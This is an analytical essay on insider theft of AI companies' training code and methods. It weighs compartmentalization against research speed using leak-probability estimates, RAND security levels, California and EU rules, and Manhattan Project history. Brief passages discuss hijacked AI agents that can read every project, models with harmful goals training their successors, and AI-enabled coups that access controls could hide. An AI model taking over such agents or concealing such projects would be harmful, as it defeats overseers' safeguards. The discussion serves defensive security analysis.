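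Google had a better opportunity on December 8, when it knew that Ding had sent company files to a personal account and had records of his earlier uploads. Checking one suspect's history is far easier than sorting through six million events a day. If Fuller had reviewed those records before accepting Ding's statement, Google would have found the first account in time to act before Ding downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer.

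### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in a federal court in California. According to its complaint, Li copied confidential files about its Grok models from his work laptop to his own storage shortly before he resigned, having accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. He had helped develop and train Grok, according to the complaint, so he probably had good reason to open much of what he allegedly took. In early September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order was preliminary, and she did not rule on whether xAI's allegations were true.

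The alleged beneficiary in Li's case was a US competitor rather than a foreign state. Ding's case looks more like Li's since Chhabria's ruling, because the only beneficiaries prosecutors proved were Ding and his start-up. A company that vets its staff only for ties to foreign governments could easily overlook someone whose motive is a better job.

Rivals also gain from what an engineer remembers. In August 2022 the chairman of Rongshu asked Ding whether he could tell its engineers about Google's intranet, and whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding answered that the documents were subject to such rules, "but knowledge is not" once a person has left the job, according to court translations quoted by The Wire China. He was too confident about the law, since memorized information can still be a trade secret. But a company has no log of what an engineer remembers, and it usually can't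 stop him from using his general skills for a competitor.

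## What stolen code is worth without the model weights

OpenAI says that its monorepo contains no model weights. People who still consider wide access to the code a serious espionage risk argue that the code reveals algorithmic secrets, that these secrets make models cheaper to train or run, and that a rival with its own chips can use them. If any of these claims is false, the stolen code is worth much less.

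*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organization RAND, is the most detailed public analysis of this kind of theft. It points out that someone who steals a better training method has no finished model to run, but can apply the method to every model he trains afterwards. It concludes that some methods are, in certain respects, more strategically valuable than any single model.

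### What a reader of the code would learn

Some algorithmic secrets fit into a few sentences, while others, such as a complete training pipeline, take tens of thousands of lines of code. A thief needs the code most for the long ones, which nobody could memorize. A short idea can also leak from a design document or a chat message. Experts at RAND's workshop said even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak in a conversation at a party.

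The code may also be worth less without the training data. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better training data. A thief who reads the programs that clean and select the data would learn how the company chooses it, but would still have to get the data, some of which may be text that the company bought or paid experts to write.

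### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much less computing power it takes each year to reach the same performance. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models by how well they predicted text, when they came out and how much computing power went into training them. It found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3.

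Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied the cost of running models instead. They measured how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell, using only open models to control for competition, and divided by the fall in hardware prices to get an efficiency gain of about three times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sets this figure and the earlier one for training beside a guess of about four times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three numbers are close, but this is weak confirmation because one is for training, one is for running models and one is a guess. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks on a single scale and gives somewhat higher estimates.

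Other estimates are much further apart. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at only about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay the same, which deliberately excludes gains from better data. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line to show how quickly the least computing power used to reach each level of capability has fallen. This measures how quickly others catch up with a level that somebody has already reached, and probably includes gains from better data and from training on stronger models' answers. More recently, Epoch AI itself has put the gain at several times a year, possibly ten or more, and said that changing some of the assumptions could shift certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

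More hardware matters too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that computing power for training grows about five times a year and that better methods add a gain of about three times, for a combined gain of about 15 times. Methods account for about 40% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied gains into sums. With the same growth in computing power, their share would be 23% if methods improved 1.6 times a year and 59% if they improved ten times.

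Better methods therefore make models considerably cheaper even on the lowest estimate. But these figures cover the whole field, including published methods. They don't show how much of the gain comes from secrets, or from any one company's secrets.

### A method that halves the cost of training

Suppose a rival plans a $1 billion training run, and a stolen method halves the computing power it needs. The rival saves $500 million. The $1 billion figure is assumed, but it is plausible for a leading company. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that presumably includes serving customers as well as training.

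The real saving depends on how soon the rival gets the stolen method working. Suppose it starts a $1 billion run every six months, would have discovered the method itself after eight months, and spends $100 million on engineers and test runs to get it working. If this takes four months, only the run that starts in month six benefits, and the rival saves a net $400 million. If it takes nine months, the rival has wasted the $100 million, because it would have discovered the method by then anyway.

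A rival that can't buy enough chips may care less about the money. It can use the same computing power as before to get a model that would otherwise have required twice as much.

The saving is modest for a small training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, so halving that would have saved $2.8 million. But that figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts put DeepSeek's total hardware spending well above $500 million, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. A thief who learns which experiments failed can also avoid some of that spending.

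Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an imaginary AI company whose secret training recipe is worth "hundreds of millions of dollars in compute savings". That figure is about the same as the saving on the $1 billion run, but they offer it as an illustration and do not estimate what any real theft would cost.

### Who could use a stolen method

A thief without chips, data and good engineers has little use for a stolen training recipe, but could sell it to someone who has all three. The most worrying buyers are therefore other frontier AI companies and governments that can supply a company with chips. There are few such buyers, but they include the adversaries that OpenAI's staff were worried about.

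Techniques that are applied after the main training run, or that get better answers from a finished model, can be cheap to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams or even individuals could use them to strengthen models that anyone can download. A thief with a modest budget might get more from these techniques than from a company's main training program, even if the program is more valuable to a large rival.

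The spread of a method may or may not harm anyone besides the company that lost it. A technique that makes every model cheaper would help both hospitals and hackers, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its overall effect on society highly contested. The harm is clearer when a method makes it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction.

### Why the secrets might not matter

Many of the best methods are public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' examples of valuable methods include the transformer, the Adam optimizer and rules for balancing a model's size against the amount of data. Researchers published all of these, so nobody has to steal them. However, the list could hardly have included methods that are still secret, and a company that publishes a technique may keep back the details that make it work at scale.

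Secrets also lose value as other researchers find the same method or a better one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some give a company an advantage for only weeks and others for years. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, the field matches a method that halves training costs in about eight months. If efficiency instead improves 1.6-fold a year, this takes about a year and a half, and at MIRI's estimate of 60-fold a year, it takes two months. So the faster methods improve, the more a company's secrets are worth together, but the sooner each one loses its value. The 60-fold estimate therefore supports the view that algorithmic secrets are precious, but it also implies that last year's secrets are nearly worthless.

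This argument is a good reason not to worry about an old clone of a monorepo. It is weaker for an insider or intruder who keeps access for two years, because he gets each new method as the company develops it.

Staff who leave also remember the methods they used. The 20 experts RAND consulted worried more about human sources than about any other kind of threat, and thought even amateurs could feasibly learn secrets from former employees. Closing a repository doesn't reduce this risk. But a researcher who leaves mostly remembers her own team's work, and probably not the exact settings, whereas a monorepo may contain many teams' methods with their settings.

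Code can also be hard to use outside the company that wrote it. A training program may depend on dozens of internal tools, a particular kind of chip and a data center wired in a particular way. This is less of a problem for a thief who takes a monorepo rather than a single project, since he gets many of the internal tools too. He can also read the code, with a coding agent's help if necessary, and write his own version for his own chips instead of running the original.

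The argument that wide code access is dangerous even without the weights applies most strongly to a well-funded rival that gets recent methods and can use them within months. It applies much less to a criminal gang, which would probably rather have the weights or passwords.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) left source code out of its earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, and concentrated on weights partly because a thief can misuse a stolen model immediately. It also considered weights easier to protect because they take up terabytes and few people need to read them directly. An engineer can memorize a model's design, and many more people need to know it.

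The report defines each of its five security levels by the attackers it should be able to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later created matching levels for methods. The table gives one example of what each level adds.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of their operation | For weights | For methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Log access to sensitive assets | Run security software on key devices |
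| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Keep weights on servers, not laptops | Share sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Let staff use weights only through software that hinders copying | Divide methods into formal compartments |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Limit in hardware how fast data can leave | Give each compartment its own encryption keys |
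| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Store weights on a completely isolated network | Bar staff from working in two top compartments at once |

The operation size given for level 3 is that of outside criminals. An insider has far less money and expertise but starts with access that those criminals lack.

RAND's Level 2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. To stop them at Level 3, RAND recommends reducing the number of people who can access the weights and making the remaining users work through software that lets them run the model but makes it hard to copy. These measures also help against an outsider who takes over an employee's account. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with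 access fell to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

These measures are harder to apply to code, because engineers have to read a program to fix it, while researchers can test a model without seeing its weights. So a company could reach level 3 for its weights while letting thousands of engineers read its training methods. RAND recommends least privilege for other sensitive assets from level 1 up, but a company can follow that rule and still have an open monorepo.

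A company may deliberately choose different security levels for its weights and its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its methods because it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. At level 1, their imaginary company lets any logged-in employee read any team's methods. The monorepo that Reuters' sources described looks similar, at least for people with access to the code and the projects stored there. OpenAI's separate, restricted repositories would meet a higher standard.

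### Work on the highest level

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, has since proposed a US program to reach that level. The proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for work on hardware, software, facilities and staff vetting.

A nonprofit called the SL5 Task Force has begun to write the detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft published in March, is meant to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could then switch to it within six months. The acknowledgments include Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, but this doesn't mean that he or OpenAI endorses the draft.

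Unlike those in RAND's 2024 report, the draft's protections expressly cover more than model weights. Its critical assets include AI research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable models. Researchers would work on a network with no outside connection, and only people with the highest of five internal clearances could enter the secure areas unescorted.

The draft still applies its strictest rules to the weights, which would sit in special enclaves inside the isolated network. Physical limits on bandwidth would prevent anyone from sending out a file that large, but they would not stop someone from sending out a training method that fits on one page. The draft relies on the isolated network, secure buildings and trustworthy staff to protect methods. It also lets companies choose less demanding building standards if they are mainly worried about the theft of weights and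 encryption keys rather than methods.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for level 5 without government help. Vetting matters more for protecting methods than for protecting weights, because a disloyal researcher can remember a method.

### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53 (2025) requires AI companies to publish and follow a safety framework if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". This clause covers insiders, but it applies only to weights, not to source code or training methods. It also doesn't set a minimum level of security for the weights.

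The rules on reporting incidents are narrower still. A company must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death, injury or another harm the law lists. Stealing a copy of OpenAI's entire monorepo would not by itself trigger a report. The law's provisions on trade secrets are meant to prevent their disclosure through the documents it requires. Companies may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, and state officials must consider them when sharing or publishing reports.

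A company could still choose to bring its code under the law. If OpenAI promised in its framework to restrict access to its training methods, its duty to follow the framework would presumably cover that promise too. That legal risk gives the company a reason to leave such a promise out.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) goes into more detail. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that don't follow the code must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against them since August 2, 2026.

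Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the code of practice promise to protect their models and physical infrastructure against unauthorized access and theft. They must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. The specific measures protect "unreleased model parameters", or weights. Companies must keep a register of all copies of the weights, encrypt them, limit how many people can reach them, and check the backgrounds of staff who might gain access. They can use other measures if these achieve the same goals.

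None of these measures requires a company to restrict who can read its training code. Some of the general ones would protect the code anyway, such as stronger logins, monitoring software on every device and training staff to recognize insider threats.

Under the EU code, a company must also send the EU's AI Office a report before releasing a model. The report describes the model's design and training method, and outlines the techniques the company intends to use over the next six months. The descriptions can be high-level, and the company may send them through a secure channel. Still, the report would interest a spy, and it creates another copy of information that the code doesn't require the company to protect internally.

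Lawmakers have a reason to protect model weights first: a stolen model can endanger the public right away, whereas a stolen training method first harms the company that developed it, which already wants to keep it secret. But a company deciding how tightly to guard its code will weigh its own losses against the inconvenience to its engineers. It has less reason to consider the harm to its country if a foreign government gets the method. Trade-secret law, under which a jury convicted Linwei Ding, also covers code and methods. It gives companies a reason to restrict access but doesn't require them to.

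## How far dividing access would reduce the risk, and what it costs

California's and the EU's rules largely let AI companies decide who can read their training methods. A company deciding whether to divide access to its code has to weigh the leaks this would prevent against the work it would slow down.

Suppose 2,000 employees can read all ten of a company's secret projects. Each employee has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, either on purpose or because an outsider takes over their account. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14%, so the chance of at least one leaker is about 86%. If a leaker takes all ten projects, the company loses an average of about 8.6 projects a year.

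Now suppose the company gives each project its own 60 readers, and the other 1,400 employees can't read any of the projects. The chance that a particular project leaks is 1 − 0.999^60, or about 6%. The chance that at least one of the ten leaks is 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%. But each leaker can expose only one project, so the average loss falls to about 0.6 projects a year.

Dividing access therefore does more to limit the size of a leak than to prevent one. The company in the example would still have a leak almost once every two years.

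### How uncertain the 0.1% is

Research on espionage suggests a much lower figure. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), Katherine Herbig's study for the US Defense Department, covers 209 people, or about three a year. Several million Americans hold security clearances at any one time, so that is roughly one known spy a year per million clearance holders.

This figure is probably far too low for an AI company because it leaves out spies who were never caught, employees who took secrets to a competitor, and compromised accounts. Hacktron's researchers took over several accounts at OpenAI in a few days.

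Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, had a much higher rate of spying. At least four people who worked there during the war spied for the Soviet Union. The laboratory had roughly 2,500 workers at its peak and had been open for a little over two years when the war ended, so the rate was around 0.1% a year. But Los Alamos is an extreme case, because it held the secret the Soviet Union most wanted and some of its staff sympathized with the Soviet cause.

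Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to think the rate is high. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if everyone at a 1,000-person company knows every secret, "I guarantee you have a leaker" and also a spy. If each employee had a 0.1% chance of leaking each year, the company would have a 63% chance of a leak in one year and a 95% chance within three, so he would be exaggerating only slightly. He would be badly wrong if each employee's chance were one in a million, because the company's chance of a leak in one year would then be about 0.1%.

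The table repeats the example with different rates.

| Yearly chance that one person leaks | Chance of any leak, shared access | Chance of any leak, divided access | Average projects exposed, shared | Average projects exposed, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| 0.01% | 18% | 6% | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 0.1% | 86% | 45% | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| 1% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 10 | 4.5 |

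When leaks are rare, dividing access cuts the average loss about 33-fold, because the number of readers falls from 2,000 to 60. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking, it cuts the loss by only about half, because even a team of 60 will often include a leaker.

### Where the example breaks down

The example assumes that leakers are distributed randomly among employees. A foreign intelligence service could instead choose a project, find out who works on it and approach all 60 of them. If this raises each person's chance of leaking to 1%, the risk to that project rises from 6% to about 45%.

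Dividing access still helps in this case. If the same service approached 60 people at the company that doesn't divide access, the chance of a leak would be about 92%. It could also choose the 60 who were deepest in debt or angriest with their boss, whereas at the company that divides access it can only choose from the people on the team.

Some methods also need more than 60 readers. If 600 engineers have to read a technique that makes every model cheaper to run, the chance that it leaks is 45% even without a recruiter. The company can reduce the number of readers by giving other teams a finished program that runs the technique, without the source code. This works well for a stable tool but badly for one that other teams often need to modify.

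The example probably exaggerates the losses at the undivided company, because few leakers would take everything. If each leaker had a 30% chance of taking any given project, the average loss there would fall from 8.6 projects a year to about 4.5, still nearly eight times the loss at the divided company.

Employees may also share reasons for leaking. Layoffs or a bitter fight among executives could turn many people against the company at once. Suppose nobody leaks in four years out of five, and in the fifth year each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking. The average chance is still 0.1% a year, but dividing access now cuts the average loss only fourfold, from two projects a year to about 0.5.

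### Administrators and agents that can read everything

Administrators still have to run the servers, make backups and fix broken permissions. If 20 of them can read all ten projects, the divided company's average loss rises from about 0.6 projects a year to 0.8, and the company has a 2% chance each year of losing all ten to a single administrator. With 200 administrators, the average loss rises to 2.3. The company should keep this group small and watch it closely, and it can require two administrators to approve any unusual access.

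AI agents can undo the division of access more thoroughly. If all 2,000 employees can question an agent that reads every project and doesn't enforce their permissions, every employee can effectively read all the code again, and the chance of a leak returns to 86%.

Checking permissions avoids this problem, but an agent that searches the company's code for security flaws still has to read all of it. If an outsider had a 5% chance each year of taking control of that agent, the divided company's average loss would nearly double, to about 1.1 projects.

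AI agents already do much of the work at AI companies. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. This suggests that a company that reviews only its employees' permissions could miss most of the activity on its systems, although the ratio doesn't show what the agents could read.

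People can't easily supervise their agents by reading everything the agents produce. Even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their work week to do this, according to Wilmers and colleagues. Limiting what an agent can open is therefore more reliable than expecting its user to notice when it opens the wrong folder.

### Slower work and less reuse

Potvin and Levenberg favor Google's monorepo partly because it makes shared code easier to change and lets engineers build on each other's work instead of duplicating it.

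A monorepo also prevents a common problem with versions. If a payments program uses two libraries that need different versions of a third, the program may not work. Google mostly avoids this by keeping a single current version of each library, and an engineer who changes a library has to fix whatever the change breaks.

In a survey by Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues for *Advantages and Disadvantages of a Monolithic Repository* (2018), Google's engineers said they preferred the monorepo mainly because they could see the code and dependencies were simple.

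Most of these benefits come from ordinary code, such as storage systems and testing tools. A company can leave that code open while restricting its most valuable methods, much as Google did.

Dividing access does more harm in research, where it is hard to predict who will need an idea. A researcher who can't see another team's failed experiment may repeat it, perhaps wasting millions of dollars in computing time. Or she may know how to fix the experiment but never hear about it. A searchable list of short project summaries would help her find the right person to ask, but it would also be useful to a spy.

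Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in April 2026, thinks AI companies are unwilling to accept such drawbacks. In an X post quoted by AsiaOne, he wrote that competition is so tense that their leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect against the country's greatest adversaries. Reuters wrote in the same article that extra security can delay AI development and might complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

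DePue may well be right about leaders' priorities, but his post doesn't show how much speed a company would lose by dividing its code. A company also gains less from moving fast if a rival can steal each new method within weeks.

IFP, a Washington think tank, accepts that speed and security conflict but argues that the US can develop the necessary security alongside more powerful AI if it starts now. This approach works well for security measures that take years to build, such as secure data centers or better access software, but it does less to help an engineer who needs a file today and has to wait until tomorrow for permission.

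To estimate roughly what the delay costs in the invented example, suppose dividing access takes up 1% of each of the 2,000 employees' working time, and a year of one employee's work is worth $1 million. The delay then costs the company $20 million a year. At a leak rate of 0.1%, dividing access prevents about eight exposures a year, so it is worthwhile if the average exposure would cost the company more than $2.5 million. At a leak rate of 0.01%, the average exposure would have to cost more than about $11 million, and at one in a million, more than $1 billion.

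The decision therefore depends heavily on the leak rate, which is the number companies know least about. An important training method is probably worth more than $11 million to the company that invented it, since it could save a large rival hundreds of millions, but few methods are worth $1 billion.

If dividing access took up 10% of everyone's time, all these thresholds would be ten times higher. The company would also fall about five weeks further behind schedule every year, which its leaders might consider worse than the wasted wages. DePue's argument is strong against dividing everything, but much weaker against restricting a handful of methods that most employees never need to see.

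### Fewer people who can notice a dangerous project

Restricting access to a project also hides it from colleagues who might object to it. This matters because an AI company can use a powerful model internally for months before the public or a regulator learns about it. During that time, employees may be the only people able to raise the alarm.

People worry that a company will let a model with harmful goals help train its successors, or that a few people at the top will use powerful models for their own ends. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power without needing many other people to cooperate. Such a group could more easily hide its plans in a company where employees are used to not asking about each other's work.

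Dividing access reduces leaks because fewer people can read about each project, and it reduces warnings for the same reason. Suppose each person who can read about a dangerous project has a 2% chance of recognizing the danger and reporting it. With 2,000 readers, at least one will almost certainly report it. With 60, the chance falls to about 70%. The real difference is probably smaller, because most of the 2,000 would never look at the project, and the 60 who work on it understand it best. But those 60 may have the most to lose if the company cancels the project.

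Employees can learn what a project is for and what could go wrong without reading its training method. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, takes this approach. In version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, the company promised to share unredacted reports on its models' risks with its "regular-clearance" staff. It expected these employees to be able to object if the public version left out something important.

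Anthropic also promised to let staff report violations of the policy anonymously, give them more than one person to report to, and protect them from retaliation. It has revised the policy several times since then and lists version 3.4, effective July 8, as the latest.

These measures answer much of the objection, but people outside a project still can't easily tell if its risk report leaves out a danger, by mistake or on purpose. A company can reduce this problem by letting a few safety staff from other teams inspect the project itself. This slightly increases the number of people who could leak. In the invented example, five inspectors would raise a project's yearly risk from 5.8% to 6.3%.

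Dividing access can also keep a few people from having too much control, provided they don't also control how access is divided. Anthropic recommends that once AI can greatly speed up research, companies use strong compartmentalization, monitoring or other controls to stop employees, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on how staff may use models. This recommendation concerns the misuse of models, not the theft of training methods.

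For the same stage, Anthropic planned to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders. This could catch both thieves and reckless managers. But the logs would presumably reveal a lot about the projects, so the system that searches them would need strong protection.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs, used compartmentalization. It employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most did not know what they were making. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wrote in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), that each person should know what he needed for his job "and nothing else". He believed this rule also made people more efficient by keeping them focused on their own work.

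Many scientists disagreed. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, complained that the rules slowed the project because people who needed each other's results could not discuss them. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded Groves to let scientists there talk fairly freely among themselves, so the laboratory became one large compartment, closed to outsiders.

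The physicist Richard Feynman later gave an example of how secrecy can slow work. A group of young technicians at Los Alamos ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and they took nine months to finish three problems. Then Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb. They became excited, invented better ways of working and finished nine problems in the next three months. Practice must have helped too, so knowing the purpose can't account for all of the ninefold improvement. But the example is a reason not to assume that secrecy takes up only 1% of people's time.

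Feynman also described how secrecy nearly caused an accident. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, workers were storing it in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because nobody had told them enough about the material to recognize the danger. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed the problem only because he knew about the work at both sites. Los Alamos then insisted on explaining the danger to the people at the plant.

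Compartmentalization can't keep a secret from someone who needs it for their work. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to the Manhattan Project with a group of British scientists. He joined Los Alamos in 1944 and worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. A stricter rule might have kept him from learning about other parts of the project, but he would still have had to know about implosion.

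He had also worked in New York on a method of enriching uranium, and he passed on information about that too. An employee who changes teams still knows the old team's secrets, even if the company revokes the old permissions the same day.

David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, also spied for the Soviet Union but knew much less than Fuchs. He supplied rough sketches of parts he had seen in the workshop. Groves later testified that the information from Greenglass's spy ring was of minor value. The two spies differed partly because Greenglass had less education, but the difference is also what we would expect if access limits what a spy can steal.

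George Koval, another Soviet spy, had access closer to that of an administrator who can read everything. He monitored radiation at Oak Ridge and later at a site in Dayton, Ohio. Radiation had to be checked wherever people handled dangerous material, so his job took him into many places that ordinary workers could not enter.

Compartmentalization on the Manhattan Project probably kept most workers from giving away much, but it failed against well-placed spies. AI companies have much less control over their employees than the Army had at Los Alamos, where it censored the mail and scientists couldn't leave for a better-paid job at a rival project. AI companies should therefore expect compartmentalized information to leak more often as people change jobs. But they can log who opens a file, whereas the Army could not log conversations.

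### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said

In his 2023 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that Anthropic had recently begun to limit knowledge of each of its "compute multipliers", innovations that make training more efficient, to the people who needed it. He said that a very small number of people could leak all of them, while a larger number could leak one. He compared this to the methods of intelligence agencies and urged other AI companies to do the same.

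This is very close to the divided company in the invented example, including its small group who can read everything. Anthropic also started early, and dividing a young company's code is much easier than splitting up a monorepo that thousands of engineers already depend on. Amodei was comparing Anthropic with other companies of about 150 people. If each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking each year, a company of that size would have only a 14% annual chance of a leak even if everyone knew everything.

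His description is a chief executive's account of his own company, and he declined to give details. It also predates most of Anthropic's growth, so it doesn't show how many people can read each method today.

Anthropic has acknowledged some of its limits. Amodei said in the same interview that a state could steal the company's model weights if it made this a top priority. In May 2025, Anthropic changed its policy so that its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections it uses for more capable models, no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" explicitly. After the change, meeting the standard didn't prove that Anthropic could catch such people, though it may still have been trying to.

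Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has tightened its rules on what researchers can publish, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. Current and former employees said that they could not publish some papers and had to delay others. Researchers may not publish papers that reveal secrets about Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

Limiting publication makes it harder for competitors to learn a method legally. It may also hide which researchers know the method, since a paper lists its authors. But it doesn't affect which Google employees can read the method. The best public evidence on employee access is still the 2016 description of Google's monorepo and the conflicting claims at Ding's trial, and neither shows who can read Gemini's training code now.
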